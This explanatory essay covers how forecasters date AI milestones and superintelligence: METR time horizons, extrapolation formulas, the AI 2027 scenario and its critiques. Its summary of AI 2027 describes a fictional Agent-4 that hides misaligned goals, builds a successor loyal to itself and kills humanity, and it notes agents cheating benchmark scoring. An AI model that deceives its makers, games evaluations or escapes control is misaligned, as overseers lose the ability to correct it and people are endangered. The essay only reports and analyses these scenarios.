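# Forecasting when artificial superintelligence will arrive: how scenario writers choose a date, and what their scenarios can and cannot show

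## What is being dated, and the kinds of forecast that give a date

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For decades, people have predicted when it will arrive, and when the human-level AI that would come first will arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil named 2029, and he has kept to that date. Since 2001 Shane Legg, who went on to found the AI company DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. These examples come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, sets out its own forecasts. People in the field call a forecast of when such AI will arrive a timeline, and they call the period from automated coding or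 automated AI research to superintelligence the takeoff.

### Reading a date

Moravec named only a year, while Legg also gave a probability, which is better practice because nobody can know the year. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and leaves some for the possibility that the event never happens. The published year is one point in that spread.

A forecast can be represented as a hundred slips of paper, each marked with the year of arrival in one of a hundred equally likely futures. In this invented example, 4 slips are for 2027, 18 for 2028, 14 for 2029, 10 for 2030, 8 for 2031, 7 for 2032 and 6 for 2033. The other 33 are spread over later years. In date order, the ninetieth slip is for 2060, and the last ten are for years after that or are marked "never". The mode, or modal year, is the single most likely year of arrival, here 2028. The median is the date by which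 the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. Here it is 2031, the year on the fiftieth slip. The tenth slip gives the 10th percentile (2028) and the ninetieth gives the 90th percentile (2060).

The mode is earlier than the median here because the possible arrival dates start at the present and have no upper limit. A mean would be useless because "never" cannot be averaged with dates.

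Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile for full automation of coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, but the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median. A reader who hears only "2032" misses both the fair chance of a much earlier date and the long tail of later ones. Forecasters who work together can also differ. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which accompanied the AI 2027 scenario described below, lists three forecasts for one coding milestone, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. The narrowest of the three ranges runs from 2026 to 2040.

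### Extrapolations, models, surveys and scenarios

A trend extrapolation gives the date at which a measured quantity would reach a chosen level if it continued on its past trend. For example, at the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project put the yearly revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. To reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold, which at that rate would take about six years, until the end of 2031. The chosen level is the weak point, because nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything).

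A simulation model produces a distribution of dates. The forecaster writes equations for how computing power, human labour and AI systems themselves drive progress, then runs them many times on a computer, each time with inputs drawn at random from ranges the forecaster has set. The output looks more objective than it is. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, and in December 2025 it added a similar disclaimer to its older model, *Timelines Forecast*.

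A survey summarizes opinion, usually as the median answer, which can shift by decades with the wording of the question. Prediction markets and forecasting websites also pool opinions, but they reward people for being right.

A scenario is a connected story of one possible future. Its events have dates, but the story as a whole usually has no probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, compares using such scenarios to defence planning, where planners prepare for a crisis even though they may disagree about how likely it is.

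Forecasters combine these methods. They feed a trend into a model to get a date, and a writer sets a story around that date. Before publication, the forecaster usually adjusts the model's output for whatever the model leaves out, producing an all-things-considered forecast. Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030, but he moved it to mid-2032, chiefly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found, and partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress.

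### AI 2027

The best known dated scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They published it on 3 April 2025, with research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals that AI systems might acquire. They say that their goal is predictive accuracy and that they are not recommending anything. In its *Footnotes* to the scenario, the AI Futures Project adds that it hopes none of it happens. The year in the title was the single year they thought most likely, and their median forecasts were later. They were also more confident in some details than in others. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goal that the story assigns to its AI.

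The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. In early 2026 a system named Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they otherwise would, and by January 2027 Agent-2 has tripled the pace. China steals Agent-2 in February. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-4, an even better researcher, follows in September. Its goals differ from those its makers intended, and it hides this. The news leaks, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue. In the "race" ending they continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, the two countries automate their economies in competition with each other, and around 2030 the AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the committee brings in outside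 researchers and returns to systems whose written reasoning people can read, and the resulting superintelligence obeys the committee. The pace is very fast in both endings. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's own summary, has AI passing human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028.

### The milestones

A forecaster first has to define the event, because a probability means little until it is clear what would count as the event happening. Anthropic, for example, had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to state that prediction more exactly before giving it a probability, and remarked that Anthropic could have made it more precise. The probability it gave was about 6%, an estimate that predates the evidence of late 2026.

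The term AGI does little to specify what is being dated, because people use it in different ways. Sarma and colleagues found it used for systems that do most economically valuable work, systems that match a typical human in most professions, systems that set and pursue their own goals, and systems that change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the term and forecasts a series of milestones instead. The early milestones concern only AI research, because the project expects automating that research to lead to the later ones.

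**Automated Coder (AC).** The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition in the model is stricter. An AI qualifies if, using 5% of a present-day AI company's computing power, it could replace all the company's human coders and the work would go as fast as it would with those coders and no AI. Because this compares an AI-only team with a human-only team, engineers may still be worth employing after the milestone.

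**Superhuman Coder (SC).** The forecasts published with AI 2027 used this milestone, which is harder to reach than AC. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast. For a company with 1,000 engineers, that means 30,000 agents doing the coding of 900,000 people. Coding here means carrying out experiments, not choosing which ones to run. An AI could replace every coder in the company, and so be an AC, but still fall far short of SC because running that many agents would take too much computing power.

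A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** is an AC that is also skilled at deciding what to try next and interpreting the results, which the AI Futures Project calls research taste. Using 1% of a company's computing power, it must show as much research taste as the company would have if all its researchers were as good as its best. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company with a SAR would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than have the best human team in the world and no AI.

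The definition of SAR has become less demanding. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, published with the scenario, required a SAR to do the job of the best researcher "but faster", and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The later definition requires only that a SAR match the best researchers, and drops the requirement of 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers. A SAR date from April 2025 and one from November 2026 therefore refer to different events, and some of the change in the date may come from the change in the definition.

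**Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** A TED-AI equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work, and this is what the AI Futures Project means when it does say AGI. If it arrived today, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it must be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. It need not do all of those jobs at once, but half of the country's AI computing power must be enough for it to do any tenth of them. The test excludes manual work, and it sets a higher standard than most surveys do because it compares AI with the best people in each field rather than typical ones. The project's dates for TED-AI deserve less trust than its dates for AC, because its model tracks skill at AI research and only very roughly converts that into skill at everything else.

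**Superintelligence (ASI).** "Much better than the best humans" needs a measure, and the AI Futures Project takes one from the spread of human ability. An ASI is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. Distance here means standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread, on the assumption that ability follows a bell curve. If *s* is the position on that scale, the condition is

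*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × (*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)).

An ASI must be three times as far above the median as the best human. If the best person at some task is five standard deviations above the median, which is about one person in 3.5 million, the ASI must be fifteen above, a level that nobody in a human population of any realistic size would reach. The formula is exact, but it describes skill far beyond anything anyone has measured, and it is hard to say what fifteen standard deviations of skill at negotiation, for example, would look like. The 2025 wording required AI to be vastly better than the best human at "every" cognitive task, while the newer wording says "virtually all", so one skill that AI is slow to master no longer delays the date.

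No one will run these tests as written, because a company will not dismiss its engineers to find out whether it needs them, and nobody can bring a future system into the present. People will have to judge from indirect signs whether a milestone has passed, and they may reasonably disagree by a year or more about when it did. Prediction markets have to pay out, so their questions use conditions that a judge can check. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the markets' dates earlier, because a narrow, checkable event is easier to achieve than the broad one people care about.

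### What else the date assumes

Even with the milestone settled, a date can refer to the first system that exists anywhere or the first that the public can use. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-3 internally by May 2027 but has not yet released even Agent-2. A similar gap exists now. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything the public had seen. The choice also affects the trend a forecaster sees. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could still be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule out that reading.

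A system can also exist long before it has large effects. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability arrives when a system with the given ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment comes when that ability becomes part of widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast transformation, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

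People disagree about how far apart the stages will be. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains from it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a capable enough AI might help with its own adoption. Neither precedent settles the question, because electric factories needed new buildings and machines, and millions of people can try a chatbot at home without the economy being reorganised. The distinctions between stages matter to people who have to act on a forecast. In wargames held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

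Other people date different events. In a post of November 2026, Zvi lists events that a "timeline" may refer to, including the first system with a given ability, the point at which people drop out of AI research, the point of no return (after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome), a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction. Someone who fears the point of no return will care little how long the economy takes to adopt AI, since humans might lose control before most offices had changed.

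The last assumption is about whether anyone slows AI development on purpose. A forecast can be for what will happen, including any pauses and regulations, or for what would happen without deliberate slowdowns. For some time the AI Futures Project did not make clear which it meant. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that their supplementary material implied the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of them were assuming there would be none. Since August 2026 all their forecasts have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The group can therefore forecast a very fast takeoff and campaign against one without contradicting itself. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the group called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead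 of one year. If governments took that advice, the forecast dates would pass without the event, but that would not make the forecasts wrong.

Together, these choices can put ten years between the answers of two forecasters who hold the same views. Suppose both use the hundred slips described earlier to represent when a TED-AI would first exist inside a company if nobody slowed down. Both also see a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would push arrival past 2060, and both expect large effects on employment five years after the system first exists. A journalist asks each of them when AGI will come. One answers 2028, the most likely year for the internal system with no slowdown. The other answers 2038, the median date for large effects on employment when the chance of a slowdown is included. To get that date, the second forecaster moves one slip in five from every pile to beyond 2060,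 which puts the fiftieth slip in 2033, and then adds five years.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is now speeding up AI research, though it has not taken the work over. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on easily measured tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but, as Rodriguez notes, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that figure. In November Lifland and colleagues responded with a forecast that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they gave a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Zvi puts a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this line of argument. He takes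 figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI as evidence that it copes with much shorter pieces of real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening.

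## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Forecasting the date of automated coding by extrapolation requires a quantity that has grown steadily and whose future values can be interpreted. The AI Futures Project uses the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. The AI itself is usually several times faster, so the horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended.

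Most benchmarks are a poor basis for extrapolation because AI systems soon reach the top score, and scores then can't keep rising. The length of tasks that AI can complete has no maximum in principle. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says this measure has many flaws but is the most useful one his group has found.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as the length of the task, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses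 experts' estimates. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring.

METR plots the AI's success against task length and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. One way to write the curve is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H* the formula gives one half. It gives 80% when (*t*/*H*)^*k* is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is *H* divided by 4^(1/*k*).

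METR first estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two horizons imply that *k* is about 0.8, and the curve with that value predicts success at 86% of 15-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The 50% success rate is partly an average over tasks that GPT-5 can do and tasks that it cannot. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third.

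METR times people who have never seen the task before. Someone who works with the same code every day would finish sooner, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

### The latest figures and the ceiling of the task set

On METR's current scale, GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of under four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours late that year. Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later at about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, and warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than that. Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at four hours.

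The warning was necessary because METR was running out of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. By February, a progress report from METR (2026) said, the best models had nearly saturated the larger set. When a model solves almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that the estimated range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and it concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that March, its estimates of recent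 models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure further progress at an 80% success rate. This matters for the AI 2027 forecasts, which use the 80% horizon. METR has not published a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

The growth rate depends on the period and the tasks. With the enlarged set, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. With the old set, the figure from 2023 was 165 days, so changing the tasks alone made progress look faster. The change also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed.

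*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), one of two re-analyses published in late 2026, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the uncertainty from failed attempts. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. These results support the slope of the trend more than they support any forecast that relies on a particular horizon being right. The slope could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

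Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Longer tasks were barely harder between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain some of the speed-up that forecasters saw in 2024.

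METR has since moved to harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) set out its evaluations of public models on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needed judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Choosing what to test is part of research taste, which the later milestones require.

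### Projecting the curve and choosing a threshold

The timelines supplement to AI 2027 projected the 80% horizon forward to the date when it would reach a chosen threshold, the horizon at which an AI would be able to do the work of a Superhuman Coder. The forecasters then added some months for such an AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortened the whole path to allow for AI speeding up AI research. The calculations here leave out both adjustments.

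If growth is exponential, every doubling takes the same time *T*. Starting from a horizon *H*₀, the horizon after time *t* is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

The supplement also had a superexponential version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes *T*, the second 0.9*T*, the third 0.81*T*, and the time for *n* doublings is

*t* = *T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1.

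Solving for the horizon gives

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − 0.1*t*/*T*)^(−6.58),

where 6.58 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9.

The supplement's central values were a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Of its two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic set the threshold at 1.5 months and Lifland set it at 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, 1.5 months is 250 hours, which is 1,000 times the starting horizon and takes about ten doublings to reach. Ten years is 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times the starting horizon and takes a little over 16 doublings.

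| Threshold | Doublings needed | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | no finite number | never | 45 months |

Counting from April 2025, the earliest of these dates is September 2027, and the exponential curve reaches Lifland's threshold in May 2031. The last row follows from the formula because, as *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches *T*/0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the curve passes every threshold by then. After 45 months the formula no longer gives a meaningful number.

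How much the threshold matters therefore depends on the curve. Lifland's threshold for an automated coder is 80 times Jurkovic's, and using it instead adds 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 on the superexponential one. Forecasters who accept the superexponential curve can disagree widely about what an automated coder must be able to do and still name similar dates.

There is little evidence for where to set the threshold. Lifland set his high because METR's tasks are tidier than the work of an AI company. METR agrees that they are tidier, since a computer can score every task, none requires dealing with other agents, and mistakes have serious consequences in only a few. It has also found that AI agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark has almost no bearing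 on whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small and biased.

Figures from inside the companies now give some idea of the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon on this work of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These estimates are crude because each curve is fitted to only two points, and researchers may have been giving the agents different work by October, but both are far below the 16 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview in the spring.

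At 80% success, Naam finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. A constant gap of that size would not invalidate the method. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay an exponential forecast by just under two years at 4.5 months each. A widening gap would be a more serious problem, because no fixed threshold could correct for it. Naam's evidence for a widening gap is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. At 50% success, however, the crude curves above give a doubling about every five months, close to the benchmark's pace. OpenAI's agents seem to have improved quickly at long tasks they used to fail, but much less at completing short ones reliably, which a company would need them to do before it could lay off its engineers.

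### Whether the horizon must become infinite

The formula reaches infinity in under four years. Lifland defends the infinite value because he expects some future AI to be better than the best human at practically every task, including very long ones. Such an AI would succeed more than half the time at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite by METR's definition. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential. He also thinks a sudden jump from exponential growth to infinity is implausible, and expects doubling times to shorten for some time beforehand.

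AI systems do badly on long tasks because they are poor at planning, noticing their own errors and changing course. As they improve at these things, length should matter less, and the slope *k* of the logistic curve would fall towards zero. If success on the shortest tasks is above 50%, the task length at which it drops to 50% would then grow without limit. Lifland concedes that METR's data do not seem to show this flattening yet.

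His other argument is that a person who can do one five-minute task may lack many of the skills needed for another, while someone who can carry out a 100-year project already has most of the skills needed for a 500-year project. The supplement's rough guess is that going from one-week to one-year tasks is about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each of those jumps is roughly six doublings, and 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, so the guess fits the 10% figure.

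METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds at a task, not on whether it does better than a person would. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so, as the supplement noted, an AI better than any human could still have a finite horizon. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, adds that METR counts only the times of people who succeeded. If one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour, and an AI can do it 30% of the time, the AI is far better at it than people are, yet its 50% horizon on such tasks is less than an hour. Lifland prefers a definition that METR's figures do not follow. It avoids the problem by assuming that the human always finishes eventually, and it requires the AI to work at least as efficiently as the human.

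Past data give the superexponential curve little support. When METR compared possible trends in March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which, like the superexponential curve, reaches infinity at a finite date. Fithian's finding that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes is also evidence against doublings already getting easier, although it concerns tasks that take hours, and Lifland's intuition is mostly about tasks that take months or years. The shorter doubling times since 2024 are evidence for a superexponential, but they could equally reflect a move to a faster exponential, caused by companies training their models for long tasks for the first time.

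Even if the horizon must become infinite, forecasters still have to estimate when. Lifland recalls giving 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower, because he found the argument for superexponential growth convincing but knew that the data were thin and that others disagreed. He chose the 10% shortening even more crudely, because it seemed "roughly reasonable". For his later model, he wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be before working out what date those estimates implied, then chose a curve that roughly matched them. When Filan asked whether someone with other intuitions could have the horizon become infinite in 2045 with equal justification, Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters find a trend that more of them can agree on.

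### The 2025 critique and the replies

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the supplement's text and code. Some of the objections concerned inputs the forecasters had treated as certain. Every simulated run started from a task length of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own estimates had wide error bars. Every superexponential run made each doubling time exactly 10% shorter than the last. This mattered more, because that percentage and the first doubling time together determine the date when the task length becomes infinite. The supplement did not explain why it used 10%.

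The Reddit user mambo-12345 had already shown how little the starting point mattered by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder still came out in mid-2026, and the median in 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which take more than 13 years on the exponential curve. On the superexponential curve, they delay Jurkovic's threshold only from 29 months to just under 45. The most likely date was earlier than that because the simulation drew the first doubling time at random, sometimes as short as 2.5 months, and then added the speed-up from AI research. An AI that can manage only 15 nanoseconds of human work can do nothing at all, so the early dates come from the assumed shape of the curve.

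When the model was run backwards with the research speed-up included, its central superexponential curve missed METR's past measurements altogether. Its "exponential" curve, which the speed-up had also made superexponential, matched them only loosely. The speed-up formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but in the same supplement, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up the algorithmic side of that progress by 3% to 30%.

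A better fit would not have settled the date, because 11 data points are too few to distinguish between the possible curves. Two curves that titotal tried, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the points about equally well. One was the superexponential formula with new values, and its horizon became infinite by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. Six possible curves, each with some argument behind it, had the superhuman coder arriving in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never. Most of the six still had it arriving within ten years, which is soon by most people's standards.

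The critique also found that a widely shared graph on the AI 2027 website did not come from the model. The graph left out the two oldest AI systems and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and its caption said each doubling took 15% less time than the last, instead of 10%. Alexander and Kokotajlo had publicly compared new models with this curve. Lifland then plotted simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the graph did not represent them. A commenter on tdo's page noted that the graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, far above GPT-5's 25 minutes. Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only months later than the graph showed. Without a research speed-up, the supplement's formulas give about two hours for that spring, so they were too slow on this point.

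Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the critique had found real mistakes and poor explanations, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed to correct the write-up and to drop one argument for superexponential growth. The argument was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, which made faster-than-exponential growth more likely. But titotal pointed out that this would mean the older models were ready long before their release dates, so the true trend is slower than the one on the chart. Lifland had already been working on a revised model, which allowed the 10% to vary. It also gave about a 90% chance that growth would eventually become superexponential, often after a delay, but titotal thought this was no better justified than the original.

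The two sides still disagreed on the main point. Kokotajlo and Lifland maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that their forecast was the best available and others should try to improve on it. They first said that the critique would not change their median much, but later said that the corrections might. In titotal's view, a poor model is not good just because nobody has a better one, and people should make plans that work under great uncertainty instead of relying on a date. The critique is strong against the supplement's probabilities, which depended heavily on an untested curve. It does much less to show that 2027 was impossible, since an early date requires only a fast doubling time and a low threshold.

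Lifland has since identified a larger error. The supplement assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research work, AI software would improve twice as fast. This ignored diminishing returns, where each improvement is harder to find than the last. Correcting this is one of the main reasons his later model put automated coding further in the future.

### Benchmarks and gaps

The forecasters preferred a second method, which extrapolated the time horizon for only part of the forecast and was meant to depend less on the shape of the curve. They first estimated when AI would score 1.5, the level they attributed to the best human, on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR had also built. They then extended the time horizon as before, but only until an AI could reliably do well-specified software projects that take a person about a month. Finally, they added separate estimates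 of the time AI would need to close the remaining gaps, such as handling larger and more complicated code, working without ready-made feedback, and becoming cheap and fast. In the version that titotal examined, the time-horizon stage took roughly 18 months and these gaps added 24.5 months, before any speed-up from AI research.

The first stage had two faults. To predict when scores would reach 1.5, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve but chose its upper limit, 2.0, themselves. They reported that other limits between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference, but all of those are above 1.5. With a limit of 1.4, scores would never reach the target. When titotal let the data choose the limit, the curve suggested that scores had almost stopped rising, which titotal did not believe either. The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where it will level off.

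The other fault was that the simulation did not use the fitted curve, which gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. The forecasters instead entered their own ranges. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said that the curve had "informed" these numbers. The critique first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word because a table in the supplement listed the ranges. A reader could still easily have thought that the dates came from the benchmark.

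The later stages also relied mostly on judgment. The forecasters had to guess what the time horizon, the doubling time and the research speed-up would be when RE-Bench was saturated, though METR's measurements would have let them start from the present. The research speed-up alone brought Lifland's median forward by four years. Nobody can check an estimate of how long a future AI will need to learn to handle complicated code. Breaking a large guess into smaller ones helps other people see where they disagree, but it can also make the total look better founded than any of its parts.

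### What the April 2026 update changed

The AI Futures Project later replaced both methods with a single model, in which the horizon grows with effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data) rather than with time. The model still requires a present doubling time and a threshold, and the group changed both in April 2026. By then the threshold was for an Automated Coder, the less demanding milestone.

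Recent measurements exceeded earlier expectations. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast from the start of 2026, which extended the trend to a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours by February. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's enlarged task set and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

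In a simplified calculation, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward more than the lower threshold does. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour and grows exponentially, it reaches three years of work after 12.6 doublings. That takes 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the threshold from three years to one then removes another 6 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the shorter initial doubling time removes 11 months and the lower threshold only 2. The doubling time is also better measured than the threshold. The actual model has more inputs, and both forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier.

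Kokotajlo's new doubling time is between METR's figure for the period since 2023, about 4.3 months, and its figure since 2024, about three months. Lifland's is slightly longer than both. Neither forecaster's figure is extreme given the data, though Opus 4.6 was an unreliable data point because its horizon might have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The threshold is harder to defend. It converts a benchmark score into ability at a real job, so it makes sense to lower it if a model with a given score turns out to be more useful than expected. But Kokotajlo relied on his impression of one model, and the OpenAI and Google figures published later in the year suggest that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do at those companies. Lifland wants to rely less on time horizons in future and more on uplift, the factor by which AI raises the productivity of the people who develop it.

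## Using the speed-up of AI research as evidence

A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons has to guess both what time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would have and the shape of the curve. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues therefore added two quantities to their model, revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. They give uplift the most weight, mainly because it is clearer how much uplift an AC would provide than what time horizon it would have.

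### Coding uplift

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus one, the extra output that engineers get from AI. The simple version of the method assumes that this extra output grows exponentially. An uplift of 2 becomes 3 after one doubling, then 5, 9, 17 and 33. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift an AC would give and *T* is the doubling time, the AC arrives after

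*t* = *T* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

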